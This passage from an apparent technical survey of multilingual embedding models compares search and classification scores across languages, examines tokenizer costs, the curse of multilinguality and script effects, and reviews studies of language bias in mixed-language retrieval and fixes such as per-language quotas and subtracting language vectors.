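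SEA-BED tests Lao, Khmer, Filipino and Tetun on classification and bitext mining but not on search, so Lao's high score with multilingual E5 doesn't measure search quality. Averaged over the 17 models, classification scores are 77.8 in Indonesian and 70.6 in Lao, while bitext mining scores are 75.7 and 51.8. The datasets differ, but the pattern resembles the African one, with a small gap in classification and a large one in tasks where the model has no labelled examples. Tetun's average for classification is 99.8, which suggests an extremely easy test.

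Search between English and two Indian languages, Telugu and Hindi, works better when the questions are in the Indian language and the passages are in English. *CLEAR*, a 2026 paper on cross-lingual training, tested this with the parallel texts in Belebele. Before any extra training, its baseline models scored 83.0 when they searched Telugu passages with English questions, compared with 91.1 for Russian passages and 90.3 for Vietnamese ones. With Telugu questions and English passages, they scored 89.0. For Hindi, the scores were 81.1 from English to Hindi and 88.4 from Hindi to English.

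The models thus seem to interpret Telugu questions fairly well but distinguish less well between Telugu passages. If so, searching English documents in Telugu may give better results than searching Telugu documents in English. The weakness would also affect searches of Telugu documents in Telugu.

### The larger languages

Among widely spoken languages the differences are smaller, at least with large models. On *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark in ten languages, the 12-billion-parameter model KaLM-Embedding scored 79.2 (nDCG@10) in English and between 74.5 and 77.0 in Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, French and Russian. It scored 70.6 in Korean, 68.7 in Arabic and 66.9 in Chinese.

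Chinese is probably not inherently harder for these models, because the much smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 69.1 in it. That model trailed KaLM by only 2 points in English but by 18 in Arabic, where it scored 50.3. Choosing a small model to save money can therefore reduce accuracy far more for Arabic speakers than for English speakers.

Polish can be compared with Amharic because Dadas and colleagues also tested BM25 keyword search and models made for one language. Across 41 Polish search tests, BM25 averaged 45.7 and EmbeddingGemma 55.2 on nDCG@10. In Amharic, BM25 scored 65.5 and EmbeddingGemma 48.9 on the same measure. So EmbeddingGemma is 9.5 points better than BM25 in Polish and 16.6 points worse in Amharic. The headlines help BM25, which explains some of this 26-point difference but probably not all of it.

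Small models built for a single language also have less of an advantage in Polish than in Amharic. Dadas and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter Polish model that scored 61.1, about 2 points above the large Arctic-Embed 2.0. The single-vector Amharic model, with 110 million parameters, beat Arctic-Embed by 10.6 points. Again, the true difference may be smaller, because the Amharic model had trained on pairs from the same sources as its test. The best Polish model, with a billion parameters, scored 64.1, and the best multilingual model scored 63.3. The Polish model had learned from BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2 through distillation, so its 0.8-point lead is partly due to a multilingual model.

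On the tests that Dadas and colleagues assembled, the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B beats the older multilingual-e5-large by 14.3 points in English, 11.7 in French, 10.5 in German, 6.9 in Russian and 3.6 in Polish. On Belebele's nine African languages, Uemura and colleagues found that the newer model scores 1.6 points lower than the older one. The tests differ, so the sizes of these changes are only roughly comparable, but the newer model has widened the gap between English and these African languages.

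### Scores by language and task

The table below shows the best multilingual model the researchers tested for each language and task, next to a comparison system. Search scores are nDCG@10, multiplied by 100. Scores can be compared across languages only within Belebele and within SIB-200, because those rows use parallel texts. In the other rows, scores can be compared only between the two systems in the same row.

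| Language | Task | Best multilingual model | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Search, 41 tests | 63.3 (BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2) | BM25: 45.7; Polish-only model: 64.1 |
| Amharic | Search, news and Wikipedia | 70.1 (Arctic-Embed 2.0, large) | BM25: 65.5; Amharic-only model, one vector: 80.7 |
| Swahili | Search, Belebele | 92.7 (Gemini Embedding) | AfriE5: 88.0 |
| Yoruba | Search, Belebele | 75.0 (Gemini Embedding) | AfriE5: 65.3 |
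| Oromo | Search, Belebele | 68.2 (Gemini Embedding) | AfriE5: 69.4 |
| Swahili | Classification, SIB-200 | 76.6 (multilingual-e5-large-instruct) | AfriE5: 76.5 |
| Yoruba | Classification, SIB-200 | 66.1 (multilingual-e5-large-instruct) | AfriE5: 67.1 |
| Oromo | Classification, SIB-200 | 57.2 (Gemini Embedding) | AfriE5: 59.8 |
| Indonesian | Average of all SEA-BED tasks | 80.5 (GritLM-7B) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small: 78.3 |
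| Tamil | Average of all SEA-BED tasks | 81.0 (BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small: 35.4 |
| Lao | Average of all SEA-BED tasks | 83.9 (multilingual-e5-large-instruct) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small: 24.0 |

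## Why do some languages still get worse embeddings?

Languages with more training text tend to get better embeddings. The effect of the text itself is hard to isolate, because languages with little of it usually also have few labelled examples and words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces, and they often use a script that few other languages share. The few experiments that vary one factor at a time suggest that training data matters more than model size or vector length.

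### A test in 275 languages

The broadest evidence comes from a test of small differences in meaning. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, built it from existing translations and ran it on 17 embedding models. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers take an English sentence and its translation. One example is "The doctor believes the treatment works" and, in the Sursilvan variety of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna".
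2. Software converts the English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one point in the graph and turns the result back into a sentence, here "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works".
3. Another model compares the two English sentences, and the software discards the new one if it still means much the same as the original.
4. The embedding model computes vectors for all three sentences. It passes if the translation is closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one.

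The software may add a negation, swap who acts and who is acted upon, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". The task is harder than ordinary bitext mining, where most of the wrong candidates are about something else. A model that guesses would score 0.5. The texts come from three collections of translations, which cover 200, 61 and 275 languages.

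Multilingual-e5-large-instruct had the best average, scoring 0.91 on the 200-language collection and 0.84 on the 275-language one. Michail and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of languages, because the differences disappear when the comparison is limited to languages that all three collections share.

The 14 smaller models had an average accuracy of 0.84 over all 61 languages in the collection, but 0.72 over its six written varieties of Romansh. They did best on Rumantsch Grischun, a standardised form for official documents (0.75), and worst on Sutsilvan, which has about 1,000 speakers (0.70). Accuracy roughly followed the number of speakers, although Vallader, with 6,500, scored slightly higher than Sursilvan, with 18,000.

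These scores may be somewhat too high. People wrote the original sentences, but software wrote the altered ones and sometimes lost a tense or other details in addition to making the intended change. A model can then reject the altered sentence for the wrong reason. This should affect all languages about equally, so it matters less when comparing them.

Accuracy also fell by about 15% between the shortest and longest texts in the 61-language collection, and by 16% between sentences and paragraphs in the 275-language one. Changing one sentence presumably moves the vector of a paragraph less than that of a shorter text. These figures are averages over all languages, so they do not explain why some languages do worse than others. But many low-resource languages have scores only for single sentences, and these probably overstate how well a model handles longer documents.

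### Training data

Michail and colleagues compared accuracy with the amount of training text using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between a language's average score and its share of CC-100, the web text used to train XLM-R, was 0.77 on the 200-language collection and 0.73 on the 275-language one. CC-100 is only a rough proxy for the models' training text, because just five of the 14 smaller models are built on XLM-R.

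Alibaba has published how much text in each language gte-multilingual-base was trained on, in both pretraining and contrastive training. The model's scores correlated more strongly with the amount of contrastive data than with the amount of pretraining data. The correlations were 0.64 for contrastive data and 0.34 for pretraining data on the 61-language collection, 0.68 and 0.55 on the 200-language one, and 0.62 and 0.55 on the 275-language one.

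This does not show that a developer should add contrastive pairs before adding pretraining text. Languages with more of one tend to have more of the other, and the test closely resembles contrastive training, since both involve picking which of several texts belongs with another. Translators may also have made more mistakes in small languages, which would lower the scores there regardless of what the model had learned.

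Experiments that changed the data but kept the same model give stronger evidence that data is a cause. For example, fine-tuning on Amharic pairs greatly improved two multilingual models, though partly because the training used the same kinds of articles as the test.

### Tokenizers and what they cost

A tokenizer learns its list of tokens from text. Strings that occur often in that text become single tokens, and the tokenizer assembles everything else from smaller pieces. If the text included little of a script, those pieces may be single characters or even bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An Amharic character takes three bytes. The table, which leaves out spaces, shows how a short sentence can be split as a result.

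| Sentence | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Children need clean water | Children · need · clean · water | 4 |
| ልጆች ንጹህ ውሃ ያስፈልጋቸዋል (the same in Amharic), cut into characters | ል · ጆ · ች · ን · ጹ · ህ · ው · ሃ · ያ · ስ · ፈ · ል · ጋ · ቸ · ዋ · ል | 16 |
| The same Amharic sentence, cut into bytes | three per character | 48 |

Real tokenizers usually fall between the last two rows or do better. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) tested 11 tokenizers on translated sentences. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-5 produced 1.22 tokens per English word and 8.97 per Amharic word. At those rates, the English sentence above would take about 5 tokens and the Amharic one about 36. The next table shows tokens per word relative to English for four of the tokenizers.

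| Language | OpenAI, older (cl100k_base) | OpenAI, GPT-5 (o200k_base) | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

These are ratios per word, though Somide treats them as ratios for the same content. Amharic often puts into one word what English says in several, as in the last word of the example, which means "they need". An Amharic document therefore has fewer words than its English version, and the ratio per document is lower than 7 or 9.

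Other researchers have found large ratios in Asian languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares token counts for the same texts in 111 languages, using Qwen3's tokenizer. Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English. Burmese and Odia need far more tokens than Amharic, although Qwen3 officially supports them and not Amharic. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts the ratio for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu at three to five. Here too, the ratio depends heavily on the tokenizer. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

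Extra tokens most clearly affect the price of embeddings, because online services charge by the token. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models still use the older tokenizer in the table, which is the worst of the four for Amharic. They accept up to 8,192 tokens at a time, enough for about 6,600 English words but only about 690 Amharic ones. Anyone who indexes a long Amharic report with them has to split it into more chunks and store more vectors, or lose the end of the text. Late interaction stores one vector per token, so its index grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

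The effect on quality is less certain. Pieces such as single characters mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to learn to build words from them, and it has fewer examples to learn from in the languages that are split this way. Michail and colleagues found that languages with more tokens per text scored lower, with correlations of −0.52, −0.79 and −0.71 on their three collections. They also report a correlation of −0.99 among the six Romansh varieties, but it is only about −0.7 when calculated from the median token counts printed with their results, which range from 58 to 65.

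Tokenizers also learn from text, so the languages they split into many pieces are usually those with little text, and the correlation may largely reflect that. Somide compared GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions in 15 African languages with the token ratios and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.04). GPT-4o got 37% of the answers right in Wolof, which needs only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and 59% in Amharic, which needs 7.4 times as many. However, 14 of the 15 languages have ratios between 1.3 and 2.3, which leaves little variation in which an effect could show up. Still, heavy fragmentation does not rule out decent results, since Qwen3-Embedding-8B came close to multilingual E5 on SEA-BED's Burmese tasks.

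### Many languages in one model

Another possible cause is that languages share the limited capacity of one network. This is usually called the curse of multilinguality, which *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) traces to the 2020 paper on XLM-R. When researchers add languages to a model of fixed size, performance at first improves for languages with little text, because the model uses what it learns from the others, but usually declines for languages with plenty of text. Beyond some number of languages, performance declines for all of them.

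Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the loss in each language:

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text per language. The other symbols are constants. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so each added language uses up some capacity. The exponent −0.04 is negative, so each language needs slightly less text as more languages are added. To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

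By the same rule, 16 times as many languages would need only about twice the parameters. Developers have increased the size of embedding models by far more than that, so competition for space should now be a minor problem in the largest ones. But the rule assumes equal amounts of text in every language, and developers can add parameters much more easily than they can find more Swahili web pages. In the same experiments, returns diminished for Hindi and Swahili once the models had trained on the same text many times. The rule also describes how well language models predict text, which is only indirectly related to the quality of embeddings.

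Two smaller studies confirm this competition between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that read text as images and so have no tokenizer. Scores in the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added, even though each language kept the same amount of data and computing. A larger model beat even the version with the fewest languages. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), where models convert informal spelling to standard spelling, average performance across languages was highest when the model covered two or three languages. With 12, it had fallen by about 40%, even though total data grew with each added language.

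*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues that model capacity and the quality and distribution of the data limit performance more than the number of languages does. This fits the results from the pixel models, where adding parameters removed the loss.

A shortage of dimensions does not seem to be why some languages get worse embeddings. Bafna and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions a vector needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and that 30 extra dimensions can be enough for 7,000 languages. Their construction joins two vectors, one for the meaning and one for the language. If both have the same magnitude, the similarity of two texts is the average of their similarity in meaning and in language.

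Suppose different meanings never have a similarity above 0.8, and the language vectors all have similarities of at least 0.9 with each other. A text and its translation then score at least (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Two texts with different meanings in the same language score at most (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90, so the translation always scores higher. The language vectors have to be close together but still distinct, and 30 numbers are enough for thousands of such vectors.

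The proof shows that good vectors exist for all languages at once, assuming that all languages express the same set of meanings. It does not establish how many parameters a network needs to compute these vectors, or whether the network will learn to produce them in training.

Bafna and colleagues then trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. In four, every measure got worse as they added languages. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, generally because the tested languages kept a large amount of text. For example, performance on ten large languages stayed about the same when text in other languages was added to theirs instead of replacing it. Much of what people call the curse of multilinguality may therefore be a shortage of text per language.

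Increasing model size alone has not closed the gap. On the test by Michail and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding averaged 0.69 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.75 with 4 billion and 0.80 with 8 billion. LaBSE, a much smaller and older model, averaged 0.88. The test closely resembles LaBSE's training on translations, but the result shows that the right training pairs can help more than a tenfold increase in size.

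### Script and word structure

People write Bambara in both the Latin and the N'Ko alphabet, which allows an unusually clear comparison of scripts within one language. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Somide counted 2.41 tokens per word in Latin script and 10.86 in N'Ko. The content was the same, so the difference comes from the script and from how little N'Ko text the tokenizer was trained on.

Developers can reduce this penalty. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on much more multilingual text. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.3 to 3.2. The penalty is thus large mainly for scripts to which developers have given too few tokens in the vocabulary.

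Script may also affect how much training on one language helps a model with another. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages, languages that shared a script helped each other more, or interfered less, than languages that didn't. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family. They suspect that shared tokens are a main reason. Results from the pixel models support this explanation, since adding languages in new scripts hurt performance no more than adding languages in a script already covered.

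The effect of word structure is harder to separate from the way researchers measure it. Zulu, Xhosa and Shona build long words from many parts, and in Somide's tests they took 2.6 to 2.8 tokens per word, compared with 1.6 for Hausa. But a long Zulu word carries more meaning than a short Hausa one, so the higher count need not be a disadvantage. Yoruba words are not especially long, but the language marks tone with accents, and despite its Latin script it had the highest ratio of any language with GPT-4o's tokenizer in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*.

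It seems that a lack of data can hold a language back even when its script causes no difficulty. Wolof, Lingala and Twi all use the Latin alphabet and have ratios below 1.6, yet GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in each. None of these studies separately tests the opposite case, a language with complex words or a rare script but as much text as English.

### How far search training carries over

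If a language has no search data of its own, its results depend on what the model can carry over from other languages. *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, from the French AI company LightOn, presents two models that make it possible to measure this. Both use the same multilingual backbone with 307 million parameters and learned search from English pairs and their machine translations into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Swedish, Norwegian and Arabic. mDenseOn reduces each text to one vector. mLateOn uses late interaction, which finds the most similar document token for each query token and averages their similarity scores.

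The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, on MIRACL and on MLDR, a test with long documents. "New" languages are those without search training.

| Model | MIRACL, trained languages | MIRACL, new languages | MLDR, trained languages | MLDR, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDenseOn | 59.6 | 57.4 | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| mLateOn | 65.6 | 67.6 | 87.7 | 66.5 |

mLateOn did better in 30 of 31 combinations of test and language, and often by a wide margin in new ones. In Finnish it scored 74.3 against 52.5, and in Swahili 57.8 against 42.3. Finnish and Swahili use the Latin alphabet, like most of the training data, so an unfamiliar script cannot explain mDenseOn's low scores there.

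Late interaction also won in the trained languages, so part of this lead is unrelated to new languages. On MIRACL it led by 6 points in trained languages and 10 in new ones, and on MLDR by 23 and 31. Its additional advantage in new languages is therefore about 4 points on MIRACL and 8 on MLDR. Some of that may come from the datasets, because both models' training data included MIRACL and MLDR questions, but only in the trained languages.

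LightOn's team suggests that separate token vectors preserve more of what the backbone learned about the languages in pretraining, while compressing a text into one vector loses some of it. Their experiment does not test this explanation directly. Single vectors can work in these languages, since BGE-M3, a larger model trained for search in many more languages, averages about 72 on the same 13 MIRACL languages that were new to LightOn's models. Performance seems to suffer when a model uses one vector per text and has had no search training in the language.

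The languages were also "new" only to the search training, because the backbone had probably been trained on text in all of them. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, suspect that mLateOn remained weaker in Swahili and Indonesian because the backbone was trained on too little text in those languages. LightOn is more cautious in its announcement and says the tokenizer or the test may be responsible. The test is a plausible cause for Indonesian, because Cohere's 2023 model also did poorly on it.

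### Removing the language from the vector

Embeddings usually reveal which language a text is in, and this information might crowd out meaning. Han, Moon and colleagues tested this idea in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), using MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which embed images and captions in the same space. Given an image, MetaCLIP-2 ranked the right caption first 78% of the time in six high-resource languages, but 44% of the time in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. For SigLIP-2, the figures were 63% and 22%.

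A simple classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector more than 99% of the time. When the researchers removed the directions in the vectors that the classifier relied on, it did no better than chance. Results in the low-resource languages barely changed, going from 44.1% to 43.0% in one model and from 21.7% to 21.6% in the other. Removing the same number of random directions had about the same effect.

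A further experiment located the problem earlier in the network. Han and colleagues took the vector that summarises a Swahili caption three layers before the end and replaced it with the one from the same caption in English. MetaCLIP-2's score for Swahili rose from 22% to 69%, the same as for English. A vector from an unrelated English caption made results worse, so the gain depended on the caption's meaning as well as its language. The researchers also retrained only the first few layers on translated captions, which raised the Swahili score to 42% without harming results for high-resource languages. The paper leaves open whether data, tokenizers or the training process causes the vectors to diverge in the first place.

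The study gives reason not to assume that a detectable trace of language causes poor results in text-only models. But it cannot show that erasing the trace would be useless in those models, because the researchers did not test any, and text-only models learn from different pairs and handle much longer texts. The researchers also removed only information that a linear classifier can find, so a more complicated trace could remain.

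The test also ranked captions in one language at a time. If every candidate has the same language component, that component adds about the same amount to each score, so removing it can hardly change the order. In a collection that mixes languages, the component differs between candidates and could determine which one ranks first.

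## Does a search over documents in several languages find the best one?

A search over documents in several languages often fails to find the best one. A model can search well within each language and still rank an irrelevant passage in the user's language above the right passage in another. This happens because the embeddings also encode a passage's language, which gives some passages in a mixed collection an advantage unrelated to their content. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the model. In one careful test, multilingual E5 missed about half of the answers that were in a different language from the query, while BGE-M3 shows almost no such problem on several standard tests.

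### Weak and strong alignment

In *LAReQA*, Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) distinguish two degrees of alignment between languages in a model. With weak alignment, the text nearest to a query in any other language is the most relevant text in that language. With strong alignment, every relevant text is nearer to the query than every irrelevant one, whatever their languages.

Suppose someone asks a question in Arabic, and only an English passage answers it. Suppose also that a shared language adds 0.05 to the similarity of two texts:

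| Passage | Similarity in meaning | Added for shared language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, in Arabic | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Right answer, in English | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant, in English | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The right passage ranks first among the English ones, so the model is weakly aligned here, and a test that searched only English documents would give it a perfect score. In the mixed collection the passage ranks second, and any other irrelevant Arabic passage with a similarity in meaning between 0.65 and 0.70 would also rank above it. If there are 20 of these, the right passage drops out of the first 20 results, so the same small bonus does more harm when the collection has many Arabic passages on related subjects. If the right passage also existed in Arabic, that version would score 0.75 and the user would lose nothing.

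Roy and colleagues at Google built a test for strong alignment from 1,190 questions and about 13,000 candidate sentences in 11 languages. Each question has a right answer in every language. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 only if all the right answers rank above everything else. They trained several versions of multilingual BERT on English question-answer pairs or on machine translations of them. The table compares the versions on the pool of all 11 languages and on pools that contain only the language of the question. Scores can only be compared within a column, because the one-language pools have only one right answer per question.

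| Training | One-language pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs only | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Same-language pairs, languages mixed in each batch | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Same-language pairs, one language per batch | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Question and answer often in different languages | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| English pairs only, with all test texts translated into English | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The version in the second row was almost the best at searching within a language but the worst at searching the mixed pool, because in training it could rule out most wrong answers just by recognising their language. Each question was compared with 64 answers. The right one was always in the question's language, while about 57 of the 63 wrong ones were not. A simple classifier could tell this version's English vectors from its Chinese ones 99.2% of the time. For the version trained on pairs in different languages, it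 was right 54.0% of the time, which is close to guessing.

### How large the bias is in newer models

The most extreme figures are for Chinese. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, pooled Belebele's passages in ten languages and searched them with multilingual E5. For the 900 Chinese questions, the first 20 results contained on average 17.0 irrelevant passages in Chinese and 0.4 in the nine other languages combined. They therefore included, on average, fewer than three of the ten right passages.

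Such a test exaggerates the harm to users, because it counts all ten translations of a passage as correct answers. If a search engine puts the correct Chinese passage first and finds none of the other nine translations, its nDCG@20 is only 0.22, although a Chinese reader has the answer. Tests in which each document exists in only one language are more informative.

Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, tested whether search models favour passages in the question's language. They searched 7,433 web passages, each in only one of 14 languages, with questions in all 14. An unbiased model would return passages in the question's language about 7% of the time. Multilingual E5 favoured the question's language almost as strongly as BM25, a word-matching method that can hardly match passages in other languages. An open model from the company Nomic retrieved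 the languages far more evenly. It found the right passage among the first 100 results for 88.6% of questions, against 77.5% for multilingual E5.

When Goworek and colleagues replaced all the passages with their English originals, multilingual E5 rose to 94.7% and overtook Nomic's model, which scored 92.2%. E5's main difficulty was therefore probably comparing passages across languages, more than understanding the questions. But on a second test, with Wikipedia articles, machine translation into English lowered E5's result from 48.3% to 19.5%, and translation errors alone don't seem enough to explain so large a drop.

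The clearest evidence comes from *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arabic and English. It used two government websites from the United Arab Emirates, one with 390 laws and the other with travel information. Both sites publish every document in both languages, and the researchers kept one version of each, chosen at random. Software then wrote about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, each in a randomly chosen language. Because both choices were random, neither language had better documents or easier questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a language model judged that at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved contained the answer.

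| Question and document | BGE-M3, law | BGE-M3, travel | Multilingual E5, law | Multilingual E5, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Arabic | 92 | 93 | 88 | 90 |
| Arabic question, English document | 89 | 91 | 51 | 55 |
| English question, Arabic document | 56 | 79 | 41 | 64 |
| Both English | 86 | 93 | 88 | 95 |

Multilingual E5 does badly whenever the languages differ. BGE-M3 has trouble only when an English question needs an Arabic document.

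To find the cause, Amiraz and colleagues repeated the search using only documents in the language that held the answer. The gap almost disappeared, and the models found answers about equally well in all four combinations. So both models could match an Arabic question with a law written in English. But they failed when they had to rank English and Arabic passages in one list, as one would expect from weak alignment without strong alignment.

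These search failures led to wrong answers from the RAG system. With multilingual E5, the system correctly answered 70% of English questions about English laws, but only 22% of English questions about Arabic laws. Without search, the language model that wrote the answers got 27% of all the legal questions right.

Late interaction does not necessarily solve the problem. *Neural Approaches to Multilingual Information Retrieval* (2022) reports a test of whether relevant documents in different languages get similar scores. One version of ColBERT-X, a late-interaction model, gave biased scores for 15 to 30% of topics, depending on the pair of languages. Other set-ups did so for at most 12%, so the training and how the documents were prepared evidently mattered.

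### The user's language or English?

Some studies report that models favour the language of the query, and others that they favour English. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, introduced a measure that seems to show both. It is based on how far a document rises in the ranking once it has been translated:

1. The search engine ranks documents in several languages for a question.
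2. Software translates the documents that are in other languages into the language of the question.
3. A model ranks them again. Each document's gain is the number of places it rises, and a fall counts as zero.
4. The score is the total gain divided by the largest possible gain, multiplied by 100.

For example, a search for a Korean question might rank two French passages fourth and eighth. If each rose to first place, they would gain 3 + 7 = 10 places in total. If translating them into Korean moves them to second and fifth, they gain 2 + 3 = 5 places out of a possible 10, and the score is 50. Park and Lee also translated documents into languages other than that of the question. If the same passages reached first and fourth place in English, the score for English would be 70, and the model would appear to favour English over Korean.

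The test used about 2,700 questions in eight languages, with passages from Wikipedia. Documents translated into English often rose further in the rankings than those translated into the question's own language. For Portuguese questions with the model BGE-M3, the English translations scored 46.6 and the Portuguese translations 39.2.

Part of English's advantage may come from the translation software, which probably writes better English than Korean. Park and Lee repeated the measurement on 100 questions with translations by GPT-4o-mini, looking only at the first ten results. For Korean questions, English had scored 43.5 and Korean 41.2, but with the new translations English scored 42.6 and Korean 47.2. English still scored higher for French and Spanish questions.

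Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that the score mostly reflects where the evidence is. English Wikipedia contained the marked evidence for 73% of the questions, and none of the six other languages they list had it for more than 1.4%. They therefore fitted a regression that predicts the score for each pair of languages from factors including how much evidence is in each language, how large its Wikipedia is, how often its passages appear among the first 50 results, and how many questions concern places where people speak it. The corrected score is the raw score minus the predicted one, plus the overall average.

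For Portuguese questions and English passages, for example, the raw score averaged over three models was 47.2. The prediction based on the published figures is about 45.0, which leaves roughly 2.3 points unexplained. Adding those points to the overall average of 38.3 gives a corrected score of 40.6. The next table shows the raw and corrected scores for the seven languages other than English.

| Language of question | Own language, raw | English, raw | Own language, corrected | English, corrected |
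|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

On average, English leads by 3.6 points before the correction and trails the question's own language by 4.1 points after it. Park and colleagues conclude that the English preference came largely from where the evidence was, and that models fundamentally favour documents in the language of the question. This holds on average, but English still leads slightly for French, Italian and Spanish.

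There are also reasons to distrust the correction. How often a language appears among the first 50 results depends partly on the model's preferences, so adjusting for it may remove some of the preference being measured. English is also the only language with a large share of the evidence, so a regression on eight languages can't easily separate a real preference for English from the effect of that share. The results are also unstable. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and had similar raw scores for their own language, yet the correction lowered one by 3 points and raised the other by 6.

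The Arabic and English study avoids these difficulties because the language of the evidence was assigned at random. Its results suggest that a model can favour both passages in the question's language and passages in English. As an invented example, suppose BGE-M3 adds 0.05 to the similarity for a shared language and 0.04 for any passage in English. With an English question, English passages then get 0.09 more than Arabic ones. With an Arabic question, Arabic passages get only 0.01 more than English ones. This would reproduce the pattern in the results, where BGE-M3 overlooked Arabic documents for English questions but had little trouble finding English documents for Arabic questions. Multilingual E5 failed in both directions, so its bonus for a shared language must be much larger than its bonus for English.

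Other work on related models also points to preferences for English and for the query's language. Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, found that when a collection contained English documents, BGE-M3 searched it best with purely English queries. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour both English and the query's language, and that about 60% of the documents one reranker selected were in those two languages.

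Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measure different things. If most of the documents that answer a query are in English, many of the search results will be too, even if the model has no language preference. When answers are spread evenly across languages, the more consistent finding is that models favor documents in the query's language. Some models also give English an extra advantage.

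### Quotas

The simplest remedy is to reserve places for each language. Amiraz and colleagues took the ten best Arabic passages and the ten best English ones instead of the 20 best overall. Results improved by about 3 to 5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for multilingual E5, without a significant loss when the question and document were in the same language. This works because the ranking within each language is already good, and passages in different languages no longer have to be compared.

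A later step still has to make that comparison. In this system, a reranker picked five of the 20 passages for the language model, usually including one with the answer. Rerankers as biased as those in *All Languages Matter* could undo part of the gain.

The test also suited a quota unusually well because its documents were split about evenly between two languages. If 95% of a company's documents were in English, ten places for Arabic would mostly go to irrelevant passages. With 14 languages, 20 places would leave one or two for each. Amiraz and colleagues describe both problems as unsolved.

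### Correcting the vectors

Another approach is to remove the language component from the embeddings. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, took 533,000 passages with their machine translations and computed the average difference between the vectors of, say, an Arabic passage and its English original. Since the meaning is the same, this difference should mostly represent the language. They then subtracted it from the vector of every Arabic document in the index:

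$$\tilde z = z-\alpha V_{\text{Arabic}}$$

Here *z* is the document's original vector, *V* is the average difference and *α* sets the strength of the correction, from 0 to 1. The model needs no retraining, and searches take no longer than before.

The table shows nDCG@20 before and after the correction on a mixed collection of Belebele passages, for questions in four languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Hindi |
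|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.816 → 0.910 | 0.321 → 0.825 | 0.596 → 0.866 | 0.534 → 0.808 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.904 → 0.914 | 0.875 → 0.884 | 0.658 → 0.851 | 0.512 → 0.643 |
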